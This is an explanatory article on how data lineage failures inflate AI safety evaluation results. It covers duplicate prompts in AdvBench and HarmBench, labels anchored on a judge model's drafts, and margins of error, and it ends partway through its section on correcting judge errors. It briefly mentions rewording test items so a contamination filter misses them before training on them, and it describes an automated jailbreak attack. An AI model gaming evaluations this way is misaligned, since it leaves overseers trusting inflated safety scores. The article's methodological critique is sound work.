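# Data lineage failures that inflate AI safety evaluation results

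## How an evaluation result depends on the history of its data

An AI safety evaluation tests what harm a model does or could do. Evaluators send the model a set of requests, questions or tasks, decide whether each response was harmful, correct or a refusal, and publish a summary figure, such as 89% of harmful requests refused or 40% of hacking problems solved. Developers weigh these figures when they decide whether to release a model, and the figures have begun to matter in law. The EU's AI Act calls for documented evaluation evidence, as *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) points out, though the Act prescribes no particular test.

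Somebody wrote each test item (one prompt, question or task), copied it from an older dataset or had a language model generate it. Somebody also labelled it, and software reformatted it before it reached the model. Data lineage is the history of a piece of data, from its original source through every copy, edit and label to its use in a reported result. A lineage failure is an error or gap in that history that makes a reported result misleading.

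A gap in the record of a dataset's history can affect an evaluation result even where nobody has found an error. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) gives an example from outside safety. The description published with JF-ICR, a Japanese financial-language benchmark, lists 94 items, while the data file holds 253. All 253 may be sound, but if some are variants of a smaller set, any margin of error that counted them as 253 separate items has to be recalculated.

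### From source text to published number

AIR 2024, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, measures how often a model refuses requests that laws and company rules prohibit. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, describes AIR 2024 in enough detail to follow one result from start to finish.

The source text is 8 government regulations and 16 corporate policies, which Zeng and colleagues turned into a taxonomy of risks. The final score is relevant to those rules only if each category can be traced to a passage in a known version of a document. Rules change, and the benchmark's makers acknowledge that the categories will need periodic updates.

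A language model generated most of the test prompts, and people reviewed them. The evaluation result depends on which model wrote the prompts, what the reviewers changed, whether any two prompts make the same request in different words, and whether any prompt has since entered the training data of a model under test (contamination). Each prompt also has a label that records its risk category, and this label must fit the prompt as it reads after the last edit.

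During the model run, software called a harness sends each test item to the model as a prompt and stores the response. The model must receive the complete text that the reviewers approved, in the correct format for that model, and must not have access to stored answers.

Scoring adds a second label, on the response. GPT-4o is the judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. It gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for harmful compliance. Human checks of the judge produced a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure supports the judge only if the people reached their verdicts without seeing GPT-4o's and later users run the same judge in the same way. Yu and colleagues find that the record names GPT-4o but does not fully specify the interface or settings needed to do so.

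The published statistic is the share of responses that scored 1. Every response must be counted exactly once, including any that the judge could not read. Zeng and colleagues published a refusal rate of 89% with no margin of error. The other 11% includes both ambiguous and harmful responses, so it is not the rate of harmful answers.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, put the same idea in a formula. For a benchmark *b* and a model *m*, the score is

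$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

where *D* is the dataset, *P* the prompt format, *I* the procedure for running the model, *E* the extraction and scoring of answers, and *A* the aggregation into one number. Each function takes in whatever the one inside it put out, so a mistake in *D* passes through all the rest. Outsiders can seldom retrace the chain from the paperwork. Across eight cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues found that documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of 72 configuration settings.

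### Accuracy, attack success rate and standard error

Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the safety benchmarks in their review rely mainly or wholly on a yes-or-no proportion. Two such proportions recur. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's output matches the reference answer, the stored solution. If $s_i$ is 1 for a match on item *i* and 0 otherwise, then over *n* items

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

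Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is a request, $R_i$ is the response, and *J* is the judge's verdict on whether the attack succeeded (1) or failed (0). In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish *J* from the verdict an expert would reach by applying the stated policy correctly. Conclusions about safety concern the expert's verdict, and *J* is often a highly imperfect substitute for it.

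Either proportion is also an estimate. The US standards institute NIST treats two quantities separately in its report AI 800-3 (2026). Benchmark accuracy, in the summary by the news site Executive Gov, is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a wider population of similar ones. People who rely on a safety result nearly always want the second. The standard error measures how far the estimate is likely to stray from it through the luck of which items went into the test. For a proportion *p* over *n* items,

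$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, work through the case of 75 successful attacks in 150. The standard error is 4.1 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 42% to 58%. That is wide, and 150 is an ordinary size: common sets of harmful prompts hold between 100 and 500.

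The formula holds under two conditions. First, the items must be independent draws, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains, and whether they are depends on their lineage. Second, *n* must not be small and *p* must not be close to 0 or 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the interval shrinks to zero width as *p* approaches 0 or 1, where safety results often fall. If a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, still allows a true attack success rate of up to 3.7%.

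### Four kinds of inflation

An evaluation result is inflated when the reported score, agreement or precision is higher than a correct calculation on clean data would give. In safety work, inflation takes four forms, with different consequences.

An evaluation can make a model look safer than it is, with a refusal rate that is too high or an attack success rate that is too low. Beyer and colleagues showed this effect using an automated attack that searches for a string of text able to push a model into a harmful reply. They found that mishandling a single whitespace token in the target reply, an error that no reader of the output would see, could cut the attack's success rate by 28%. The attack had been aiming at slightly the wrong text, so the lower rate did not mean that the model was more robust. This is the most dangerous of the four forms because people may release a model based on the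 result.

An evaluation can also overstate a model's dangerous capabilities. Berriche and colleagues tested Gemma-4, an open-weight model from Google, on tracing reported software vulnerabilities to their root causes, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders. The scoring script could read only two of the model's 1,000 answers. Both were right, and because the script dropped unreadable answers from the denominator, Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives a score of 0.2%, which understates the model's ability, since it reached 70.9% with standardised prompts and answer extraction.

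Overestimating a dangerous ability errs towards caution, since it leads people to guard against an ability the model may lack, but it still does damage. A developer may withhold a useful model or spend its effort on the wrong hazard. If the score is already at its maximum, it can't rise when the next model is more capable. The error can also cause false reassurance later. Suppose a model answers questions about dangerous biology because it memorised the test, and its developer then trains those answers out of it. The score falls steeply, so the training looks like an effective safeguard, though the model may answer questions outside the test as well as before.

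Agreement between raters can be inflated too. When two people label the same responses separately and agree, that is some evidence that their labels are correct. If the second person started from the first one's labels, or from a judge model's, their agreement is partly copying and would be just as high if the labels were wrong. Inflated agreement with a judge model makes all of its later scores seem more reliable than they are, because people trust those scores on the basis of figures such as AIR 2024's kappa of 0.86.

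Inflated precision makes the margin of error too small but does not change the score. Miller measured the effect on two capability tests that contain families of related items. DROP has many questions about each passage of text, and MGSM includes the same school mathematics problems in several languages. A model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several questions about it, so the tenth question adds much less information than the first. Miller's correction adds a term to the squared standard error for how much scores within a family vary together. This raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM.

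A body of evidence can also look more independent than it is. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) collected 71 quantitative findings about AI progress, of which 52 came from the evaluator METR. The squares of each source's share of the findings add up to 0.542. The reciprocal, 1.85, is the number of equally represented sources that would give the same concentration. A reader who treated the findings as 71 independent confirmations would be badly overconfident.

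### Why these errors are silent

Li and colleagues call a failure silent when it is invisible in the reported numbers. Crashes and obviously wrong figures are easy to notice, but lineage failures are mostly silent because a score is an average of zeros and ones, and a zero from a garbled prompt counts the same as a zero from a considered refusal. The standard error depends only on *p* and *n*, so it too is the same wherever the zeros came from.

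Their own audit contained several such failures. They were making small edits to items in well-known safety benchmarks, such as changing the style of the answer labels, to check whether scores stayed stable when details that should not matter changed. The code stored the new label style in a field that the scoring program never read. As a result, on TruthfulQA and BBQ, which test truthfulness and social bias, the scored prompt was identical to the original in 100% of cases. A check at an older part of the code had given figures of 0.2% and 1.8%. If the fault had gone unnoticed, the scores would have seemed stable because the model was answering the same prompt twice.

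A data lineage failure differs from deliberate cheating in the developer's intent, which nobody can determine from a score because both can produce the same one. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, catalogue 44 practices that can make a reported result partly spurious, and mark each one as plausibly accidental or not. They mark eight of the ten practices that involve contamination as plausibly accidental. A web crawl may unintentionally sweep test items into a training set, or a developer may train a model on the output of another model that had seen the test, without ever handling a test item. Rewording test items so that a filter will miss them, and then training on the result, is deliberate. Leech and colleagues show that these practices exist, but they do not estimate how common they are or claim that most reported performance is spurious.

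### The precedent in machine-learning-based science

Other sciences ran into these errors before AI safety did. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) is the standard survey of data leakage in fields that use a model's predictive performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Data leakage is a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome, created by the way researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Because the relationship does not exist in the world that the claim is about, leakage usually makes a model look better than it is.

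Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews in 17 fields that reported leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. One review of machine learning in law accounts for 156 of the 648. These totals count known cases and don't measure how common leakage is across science. They call their original total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read papers without checking the code, and the essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the later total is a vast underestimate. Counts for individual entries have gone down as well as up. The preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), counted all 62 papers in a radiology review as affected, while the current list counts 16.

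Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into three main types. In one, the training and test data are not cleanly separated. A researcher may have no separate test set, may use both sets to fill in missing values or select input variables, or may leave duplicates across the two sets.

Another type is the illegitimate feature, an input that the model should not have because it reveals the outcome. In one study, the inputs to a model for predicting high blood pressure included whether the patient took drugs for it.

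In the remaining type, the test set does not represent the cases the claim is about. The test data may come from an earlier period than the training data, or from the same patients as the training data. The sample may also be skewed. For example, one study of autism diagnosis left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest.

Kapoor and Narayanan studied how leakage affects findings in civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Their search found 124 papers, of which 12 made such predictions, tested them on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage, and these were the only four that claimed an advantage for the complex models. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others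 incorrectly reused a dataset with missing values already filled in, and the fourth used proxies for the outcome as inputs. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

All four papers appeared in leading political science journals, and according to the Princeton list, nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan do not attribute such failures to carelessness. Narayanan reports several in his own applied work and expects more.

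They could make the corrections because the civil-war researchers had shared both halves of their data. Evaluators of language models can rarely do this. As Leech and colleagues note, developers usually do not disclose even a general description of a model's training data, and without one an outsider can seldom distinguish memorization from ability.

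## Duplicate test items within and across safety benchmarks

Outsiders can seldom check whether a model saw a test item in training, but anyone with a copy of a benchmark can check it for repeated items. Some repeats are exact copies, and others are near-duplicates, which differ only in wording that does not matter to the test.

Common ways of building safety benchmarks can produce duplicate test items. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for AI safety and found 26 that were built by filling in templates. HolisticBias, a test of social bias, combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptive terms to make 459,800 test cases. Language models that write test prompts can repeat the same few ideas, and merging older datasets may bring in the same request several times.

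Some repetition is deliberate. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) rewrites each of 440 unsafe requests in 20 ways, for example in slang, with misspellings or in another language, to test whether models still refuse. This does no harm as long as the file records which prompts came from the same request. Without that record, analysts count every variant as a separate request, which gives the repeated requests too much weight in the score and makes the sample look larger than it is.

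### How repeats change the score

A hypothetical benchmark has 500 harmful prompts, 400 of which are variants of 20 requests. A model refuses all 400. The other 100 prompts each make a different request, and the model answers 10 of them. The attack success rate is 2% when counted by prompt (10 out of 500) and 8.3% when counted by distinct request (10 out of 120).

Both figures are calculated correctly from the same responses. The 2% figure gives each repeated request 20 times the weight of any other, which would make sense if people made those requests 20 times as often. That justification doesn't apply when the repetition comes from a template or a language model's tendency to repeat outputs.

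Published attack success rates differ in how they count repeats. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, lists some versions of the metric that count every successful attack and others that count each attack strategy only once. Two papers can therefore use "attack success rate" for different measurements of the same model.

### Design effect and effective sample size

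Repeats also shrink the margin of error, because the usual formula for the standard error assumes independent items. Survey statisticians met this problem decades ago, when they interviewed people in clusters instead of picking them one by one. Their correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work of 1965. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have. For groups of equal size,

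$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho \qquad\text{and}\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent items that would give the same precision. Here *m* is the number of items in each group, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in scores that lies between groups. If the model always gets the same verdict on every item in a group, ρ is 1 and each group counts as one item. If scores within a group are no more alike than scores from different groups, ρ is 0 and the effective sample size equals the actual number of items.

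Suppose 500 prompts form 100 groups of five rewordings, and the correlation between results within a group is ρ = 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and the effective sample size is 500/4.2, or about 119. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, so at an attack success rate of 5%, it rises from about 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval widens from roughly 3–7% to 1–9%.

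Even a weak correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example with 25 items per group and ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 70% smaller than the nominal one.

The value of ρ has to come from the model's responses, and it varies a good deal. It can be calculated for two capability tests from Miller's standard errors. For MGSM, which has ten versions of each problem, the corrected error is 1.88 times the uncorrected error, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. For RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the ratio is only 1.10, which implies about 0.1. Responses to close rewordings of one harmful request are probably more correlated than responses within either test's groups, but the 0.8 in the worked example is an assumption.

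Repeated test items are especially misleading when evaluators see no harmful responses, which happens often. Kaur points out that, for a given rate of harmful responses, grouping always raises the chance of a clean result. If a model answers 1% of harmful requests, it has a 0.7% chance of refusing all of 500 independent prompts. If the 500 prompts are 100 requests, each worded five ways that always get the same verdict, the chance is 37%. Evaluators also cannot estimate ρ from a clean run, because the scores do not vary, so Kaur's reporting template allows an upper bound on ρ instead.

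The effective sample size is only a guide to precision. It is usually not a whole number, so Kaur advises against putting it into an exact binomial interval as if it were a real count. A beta-binomial model handles the problem directly by letting the rate of harmful responses differ between groups. A dataset's effective sample size also depends on what is being estimated. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows carried as much information as about 217 independent rows for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile.

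Sampling several responses to one prompt also creates groups. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The evaluators had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Counting prompts is legitimate, and it gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

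### The audit of AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench and HarmBench are among the most widely used sets of harmful requests. Solanke counts more than 2,600 citations for AdvBench. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) checked both sets for duplicates.

AdvBench is likely to contain repeats because its generated requests all came from one language model imitating the same 50 examples. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, the researchers wrote those 50 harmful requests themselves. In each round, they showed the model five of them, chosen at random, and asked for ten new ones.

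Golchin and Wetter gave every pair of items in a dataset a similarity score and set a threshold, which they varied from 0.7 to 0.99. They counted an item as duplicated if it reached the threshold with at least one other item, and counted the rest as unique. They then grouped the duplicated items that matched and treated each group as a single item. For comparison, they ran the same check on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after cutting it down to the size of each safety dataset.

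| | AdvBench | GSM8K, same size as AdvBench | HarmBench | GSM8K, same size as HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique items at threshold 0.85 | about 11% | nearly 94% | 84% | 96.5% |
| Threshold needed for 85% unique items | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 items had a near-duplicate, and at 0.99 more than 11% did. Golchin and Wetter conclude that safety evaluations based on these items can be inflated, since a model needs to be tested only once on each repeated request.

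Duplication is a much more serious problem in AdvBench than in HarmBench. At the 0.85 threshold, about 57 AdvBench items have no near-duplicate. The other 463 each have at least one, so they form at most 231 groups, and the benchmark contains at most about 290 distinct requests and possibly far fewer. The same reasoning gives HarmBench at least 84% as many distinct requests as items, and the correction to its standard error would probably be small unless a few of the groups are large.

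GSM8K is an imperfect comparison for AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter call it lenient because nobody expects school problems to be as varied as real attacks. But Xie and colleagues note that AdvBench's prompts are all instructions, and short instructions with the same opening words may look alike to a similarity measure even when the requests differ. This shared form may explain part of the gap between the two datasets.

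Kaur independently measured the similarity among prompts in the same two benchmarks. It was 0.18 on a measure based on word frequencies and 0.19 on one based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The prompts' similarity to 9,089 real user queries was less than a third as high. Kaur describes the benchmarks as sampling a narrow and "partially redundant" region of possible attacks. These results support the general picture of redundancy but cannot confirm the duplicate counts, because even many duplicates would have little effect on an overall similarity figure. If 520 items formed groups of five, fewer than 1% of all pairs would be duplicates.

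### How far the figures depend on the threshold

About 11% of AdvBench's items count as duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.99, 45% at 0.95 and 89% at 0.85. Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that there is no accepted threshold. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *SafetyFlow*, where AI agents built a safety benchmark automatically. The agents usually chose 0.9, which left redundant prompts in the data, so the researchers set the threshold to 0.75.

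How strict a threshold is also depends on the similarity measure. Zhu and colleagues compared embeddings, which can match two sentences that have few words in common. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a test of dangerous capabilities, compared overlapping runs of eight characters, and a score of 0.80 on that measure requires nearly identical text. Their threshold of 0.80 is therefore much stricter than Zhu and colleagues' 0.75, even though the two numbers are close.

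*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) matched benchmark questions with training texts and checked whether pairs with high embedding similarity had the same meaning. Almost none did at the low end of the sampled range, while 60–85% did above a similarity of 0.8. The rates may differ for harmful requests, but they are a reason to doubt that all of the 89% in AdvBench are true repeats. The 11% at a threshold of 0.99 is a much safer figure, though it misses thoroughly reworded requests.

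The threshold for grouping similar requests affects the margin of error less than the score. Miller's correction is calculated from the model's verdicts, so grouping requests that are really different leaves the standard error about the same, provided their verdicts are unrelated and many groups remain. Leaving true repeats in separate groups makes the standard error too small. A loose threshold is therefore better for the margin of error, but if each group gets one vote in the score, it gives too little weight to requests that should have counted separately.

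### When repeats make a model look less safe

Repeats raise a safety score only if the model refuses the repeated requests more often than the rest. If the model in the earlier example had answered all 400 variants, its attack success rate would be 82% per prompt and 25% per distinct request.

Jin and colleagues found near-duplicate questions in their own benchmark. One part of it has 200 chemistry and biology questions and measures how often a model fails to comply, either by refusing or by returning an empty reply. They found no exact copies, but 66 questions from one source, a set about laboratory protocols, formed only 28 groups, which left 162 distinct questions overall.

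When each group counted once, Claude Opus 4.5's non-compliance rate rose from 23.0% to 28.4%, and Claude Opus 4's rose from 14.0% to 17.3%. Opus 4.5's rates correspond to 46 non-compliant responses out of 200 and 46 out of 162, which suggests that it complied with all the repeated questions. The repeats had made it look less cautious than it was. Jin and colleagues' claim that duplication does not shift their averages in expectation holds only if a model treats repeated and other questions alike.

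They also calculate that a margin of error based on 200 independent questions is too narrow by a factor of 1.11, the square root of 200/162. This factor is correct for the score that weights each group equally. The ordinary score can be much less certain because the groups vary greatly in size. The largest has 12 questions, so a single change of behaviour there can move the score by 6 points. If all questions in a group always got the same verdict, the factor for the ordinary score would be about 1.56. Using the average group size for *m* in the simple design-effect formula is reasonable when sizes are similar, but it also understates the error when a few groups are very large.

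### Reuse across benchmarks

Benchmark makers often borrow from one another, so the same request can appear in several benchmarks. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) took 18% of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. The other 55% were new. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) took 10% of its 313 prompts from AdvBench and another 10% from a set called DAN, while 70% were new.

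Benchmarks can borrow test items from one another in several steps. *SALAD-Bench* (2024) gathered questions from at least seven earlier works, including the one that introduced AdvBench, and then removed duplicates. Zhu and colleagues later added SALAD-Bench to a pool of two million prompts, nearly half of them from existing datasets. An AdvBench request could therefore enter the pool labelled as a SALAD-Bench item.

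Röttger and colleagues found that reuse of existing data rose from 10 of the 43 safety datasets they reviewed from 2023 to 34 of the 59 from 2024. Of those 34, 10 consisted entirely of existing data and 24 included some. The counts cover only open datasets and end in December 2024.

Evaluation suites, which run a model on many datasets and publish the results together, can also repeat test items by including the same datasets. Röttger and colleagues found 26 safety datasets across nine popular suites. Seventeen appeared in only one suite, but TruthfulQA appeared in four, and RealToxicityPrompts, BBQ, ETHICS, XSTest and Do-Not-Answer each appeared in three. If a model is rated truthful in two suites, both ratings may come from TruthfulQA.

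For this reason, agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that has refused every request in AdvBench, HarmBench and the related competition will very likely refuse the 45 requests that JailbreakBench took from them, so only the 55 new ones add much information. The design-effect formula, applied to benchmarks instead of prompts, gives a rough idea of the loss. If five equally precise benchmarks have errors with a correlation of 0.5, an average of their scores is about as precise as an average of 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent benchmarks. The 0.5 is illustrative, and the true correlation will depend on the benchmarks and models.

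Estimates of the overlap vary widely. Zhu and colleagues searched for near-duplicates across datasets and judged around 30% of the items in each of four safety benchmarks to be redundant, and 40% in AIR 2024, the benchmark built from regulations and company policies. A loose threshold for near-duplicates raises such figures, and Zhu and colleagues were presenting a rival benchmark with less redundancy. Xie and colleagues drew on ten earlier datasets for SORRY-Bench, but after they removed duplicates and wrote new requests, only 26 of its 440 items were identical to earlier ones. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) compared 250 AdvBench requests with HarmBench and found no copies, even after standardising the text. It did find related intentions, so it does not claim that the two datasets are fully independent in meaning.

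Newer benchmarks may differ more from one another. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grouped the prompts of five recent benchmarks by meaning and found six clusters, with clear differences in emphasis. GretelAI concentrated on privacy, for example, and WildGuardMix on self-harm. Because their method compares topics, it can show that two benchmarks emphasize different ones but cannot rule out shared items.

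Benchmarks can also agree without sharing any items if they neglect the same topics. Xie and colleagues sorted the ten earlier datasets into 44 categories and found that requests about self-harm were about a third as common as requests about fraud. A model that handles fraud well but self-harm badly could score highly on several such datasets, and removing duplicates would not reveal the problem.

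## Labels that are counted as independent but are not

Repeated labels, like repeated test items, can make evidence look stronger than it is. Agreement between two sets of labels means less if someone copied one set from the other or made it by editing a model's draft, or if a judge model has the same origin as the reference labels.

### How copying raises Cohen's kappa

Raters who guess will sometimes agree, and they will agree often if one label is much more common than the others. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each use the same label for 95% of items. By chance they would match on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than guessing. Safety labels can be this lopsided when a model refuses nearly every harmful request.

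Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random.

Suppose two raters label 100 responses, each calls 50 of them harmful, and they agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. An error in merging two files then overwrites the second rater's labels with the first rater's on 40 random responses. Those 40 now all match. The other 60 still match 80% of the time, which adds 48 matches, so agreement rises to 88% and kappa to 0.76.

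Kappa does not correct for the copying, because random copying leaves each rater's mix of labels, and therefore $p_e$, about the same. If a share *c* of the labels are copies, copying raises kappa from κ to κ + *c*(1 − κ). The result also looks more precise than it is. After the merge, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.89, which excludes the original value of 0.6. Using only the 60 responses that two people labelled, the interval is 0.40 to 0.80.

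### Raw agreement in an audit of 21 judge models

Many evaluators still validate judge models by raw agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. For every judge on every benchmark, raw agreement with the reference labels was higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The gap averaged 10.2 points on RewardBench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 38.6 on MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of chatbot responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on MT-Bench, had raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51.

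Chance agreement explains only part of the gap on MT-Bench that Norman and colleagues attribute to it. They put chance agreement at about a third, since the benchmark has three labels (first response better, second better, or a tie). An agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Much of the difference may come from ties, because their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie and kappa appears to include them. RewardBench has no ties, and its average gap of 10 points is close to what chance agreement of 50% would produce.

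RewardBench also shows how misleading raw agreement can be. Its standard loading code for this kind of test puts the better response first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first response would agree with the reference labels 100% of the time. Every judge's kappa would be 0, because the reference label never varies. Norman and colleagues randomised the order to get usable figures.

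Running the same judge several times does not produce independent labels either. Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, reproduced its own verdicts almost perfectly on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Yet it changed 19% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places, which suggests that its repeated verdicts agreed partly because it made the same mistake each time.

### Labels edited from a model's draft

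To save time, evaluators sometimes show people a model's label and ask them to correct it. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with labelling from scratch. TREC is NIST's long-running series of search technology evaluations. In the 2024 exercise, 45 systems answered questions and cited web passages as sources. Human judges decided whether the first passage cited for each sentence supported it fully, partly or not at all, and GPT-4o labelled the same sentence-passage pairs. The judges worked from scratch for 22 topics and saw GPT-4o's label first for 14 others.

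| | From scratch | Edited from GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Labels | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Agreement between people and GPT-4o | 56% | 72.1% |
| Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published percentages | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Correlation between the two rankings of systems, by precision | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Correlation between the two rankings of systems, by recall | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The human judges would have produced the same 16-point rise by copying GPT-4o's label on 37% of the pairs and judging the rest independently. But the topics differed between the two conditions, so part of the rise may come from easier topics.

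Most of the change was in borderline cases. The share of pairs that GPT-4o called partly supported and people called unsupported fell from 15.1% to 8.5%. The share that GPT-4o called fully supported and people called unsupported barely changed, from 5.9% to 6.3%. People evidently still overruled the model when they thought it was badly wrong.

People and GPT-4o agreed on more labels in the editing condition but agreed less about which systems were better. Rankings based on 14 topics are noisier than rankings based on 22, so the drop may be noise. Still, the drop is a reason not to treat higher agreement on labels as proof of a better evaluation.

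### Anchoring or real help

Agreement could rise because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value one sees, or because the model's label draws attention to something the person would have missed. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The TREC study has some evidence that GPT-4o's draft labels helped the judges. Thakur and colleagues asked another person to judge, from scratch, 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the original judges. Where the original judges had also worked from scratch, this person matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the original judge 31% of the time. Where they had edited GPT-4o's labels, the figures were 52% and 37%. Thakur and colleagues also found that the original judges sometimes overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, a mistake that a draft label could prevent.

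However, this check covered only disagreements. When a person accepts a wrong draft label, the person and the model agree, so the pair never enters the sample. Estimating anchoring would require a fresh judge to label some of the agreements too.

An older experiment on grammar separates the two explanations better. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) made three sets of reference labels for the same 360 sentences. For one set, a trained student labelled each sentence from scratch and another student reviewed the labels. For the other two, students corrected the output of a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Each of these two sets used a different parser. The reviewers did not know whether the labels they were checking came from a person or a parser.

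The two parsers had accuracies of 82.3% and 82.1% against the labels made from scratch. Each scored highest against the reference set made from its own output, at 89.2% and 87.9%, and each beat the other parser there. If editing had only corrected human mistakes, it would not have favoured whichever parser supplied the draft. Another student compared the labels wherever the sets differed, without knowing their source, and tended to prefer the ones made from scratch. For the grammatical links between words, the student preferred them 64% of the time over one parser's edited set and 61% of the time over the other's.

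The harm was mostly in labels that only one parser had proposed. When both parsers had proposed the same label and a reviewer had approved it, the preference for labels made from scratch fell to 52–58%, depending on label type. Some of the extra agreement may therefore have reduced quality only slightly.

Two more recent experiments found the same effect with language models. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to tag the themes in quotes from community conversations. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama and often adopted them, which changed the mix of labels. The models' measured performance rose significantly when they were scored against labels made with model assistance. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with the model averaged 43.9% without its suggestions and 71.5% with them.

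People may not notice that they have been anchored. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, participants reported more confidence when they had suggestions, but they did not work faster or do better on questions that checked their understanding.

Anchoring is therefore well established, even among trained annotators, but nobody can say how much of the TREC rise it explains. These experiments concern grammar, citations and conversation themes, and none shows that copied or pre-filled labels caused an error in a published safety statistic. Documented cases in safety evaluation are scarce, and such errors would be hard to spot from published results unless the evaluators disclosed what each rater saw.

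### Correcting for a judge model's errors

A judge model can pass responses that it should fail and fail responses that it should pass. If people have labelled a sample of the same kind of responses, evaluators can estimate both error rates and correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

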